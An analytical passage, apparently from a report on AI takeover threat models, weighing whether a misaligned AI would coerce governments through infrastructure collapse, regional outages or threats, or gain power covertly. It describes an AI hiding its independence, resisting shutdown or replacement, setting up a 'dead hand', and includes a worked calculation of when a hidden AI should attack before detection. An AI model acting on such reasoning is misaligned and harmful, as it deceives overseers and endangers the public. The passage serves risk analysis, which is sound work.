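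Dependence on people also gives people leverage over the AI. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models this as bargaining over how to divide a fixed stock of resources. For an AI that does not care about people, there is a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other only if:

θ < 1 − the larger of x̄ and x_h

Here θ is the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep without human help, x̄ is the share of resources that people need to keep providing that help, and x_h is the share that would leave them as well off as before AI. If x̄ is 30% and x_h is 40%, a deal can be good for both sides only if the AI would lose more than 40% of its productivity without human help.

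The condition does not include the AI's capability. A very capable AI still needs people if it cannot maintain a power station, while a less capable one may manage without them if it has enough robots. If the AI is fully independent, people can stay as well off as before only if it cares about them or they could do it enough damage in a conflict. In the same example, they would have to be able to destroy more than 40% of what it could produce. Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable.

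The model also uses a standard idea from the study of war, that a side growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. A government that expected an AI to become independent in five years might therefore accept a damaging shutdown now. The AI would then have a reason to hide how independent it had become.

### Collapse, a regional outage or a threat

In most circumstances, the AI's own needs make the largest attack look worse for the AI than a smaller one. The table compares three options for an AI that still depends on ordinary power supplies.

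| Option | Cost to the AI | Cost to its opponents | What the AI could still threaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of infrastructure everywhere | Loses power when local supplies run out, then loses repairs and replacement parts | Enormous, with many deaths and little outside help | Very little |
| Outage in one region | Loses copies there and reveals some of its access; copies elsewhere keep running | Serious, but other regions can send help | Outages in other regions, if defenders do not remove its access first |
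| Threat that it does not carry out | Reveals that it exists and that it has some access | The concession, plus the cost of searching for the AI | Everything defenders have not found |

In a total collapse, people have one advantage over a computer-based AI: they can survive without electricity. Many would die, but even in the model of a worldwide loss of industry, farmers harvested more than half as much as today. A data centre stops without power, so unless the AI had its own protected supply, some of its opponents would probably outlast it.

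A threat to cause such a collapse is hard to believe because carrying it out would destroy the AI. The threat becomes more believable if the AI expects that it is about to be shut down permanently, since it would then lose little by attacking first. It also becomes more believable if the AI has set up a "dead hand" that would attack automatically, without the AI having to decide. Governments that found such an AI would have a strong reason to remove it without warning, but a failed attempt could trigger the attack.

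By causing only a regional outage, the AI could demonstrate its ability while leaving most of the economy running, including whatever the AI uses. But the outage would alert every other region, and those regions could cut connections, change passwords and put staff on site. The AI would also need to know where its own supplies came from, because a data centre far from the blackout might depend on spare parts, fuel or technicians from the affected area.

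Robots, backup power and human allies would change the comparison in different ways:

- Backup power helps first and for the shortest time. A data centre with two weeks of fuel could outlast many blackouts, which might be enough for an AI that needs a government out of action for ten days. Its own solar panels and batteries would last longer, but they are visible and eventually need repair.
- Robots would make a long collapse less costly for the AI, if they could repair power equipment and each other. RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. They could only do the work their hardware allows, however, and a robot that delivers parcels cannot rebuild a transformer.
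- Human allies could do that work now. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, but that it would take tens of millions of workers. If the number ever fell to thousands or hundreds, Cotra argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

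All three reduce what the AI would lose in a collapse, so they also make its threats more credible. Allies would be the least reliable during a real collapse, because they would need food and water and would see what the AI was doing to everyone else.

### The case for covert influence

Many researchers think that an AI seeking power would do better to avoid open disruption. An attack would reveal its access and give governments a reason to unite against it, whereas an AI that people find useful may get more access every year. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thought that AI could cause human extinction in 10 to 20 years but that people might permanently lose control in one to five. He named economic competition and psychological manipulation as the causes.

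Sienicki and Sienicki describe how this could happen without an acute disaster. In their scenario, people hand over more and more important decisions to AI, institutions come to depend on it, and people gradually lose the means to take those decisions back. Delegation alone is not enough, because people may keep the right to overrule the AI and the ability to replace it.

Ordinary deployment could also put many systems under the control of a single AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a handful of companies might each run a million copies of their best few models. In effect, about ten minds would make almost all the important decisions. If one of them ran power, telephone and payment systems, it could threaten to stop working without having to break into anything, and the country might not be able to wait until a replacement was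 ready. In the AI 2027 scenario, as Cotra notes, the misaligned AI becomes self-sufficient partly by secretly getting people to build what it needs.

Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security company Mandiant, told Axios for *The Big One* that a major AI-enabled attack by humans would probably hit a few targets or one industry, because using up the best methods on everything "makes no sense". Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, raised the possibility that a state already inside critical systems could lose control of an AI agent and accidentally cause an outage, in which case there might be no plan or demand behind it.

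The weakness of covert influence is that it takes time. Suppose developers have a 2% chance each month of finding or replacing a hidden AI, and the AI will succeed if it avoids both for five years. Its chance of lasting that long is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, so it should attack openly now only if an attack has a better chance than that. If the monthly risk is 5%, waiting succeeds less than 5% of the time, and even an attack that would probably fail may be the better choice.

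Developers already replace their leading models every few months, so an AI whose successors might not share its goals could have reason to act soon. An AI with many hidden copies, or with successors that would continue its plans, could wait. Better monitoring makes hidden influence less likely to succeed, but it can also push an AI that expects to be discovered to attack early, before it is well prepared.
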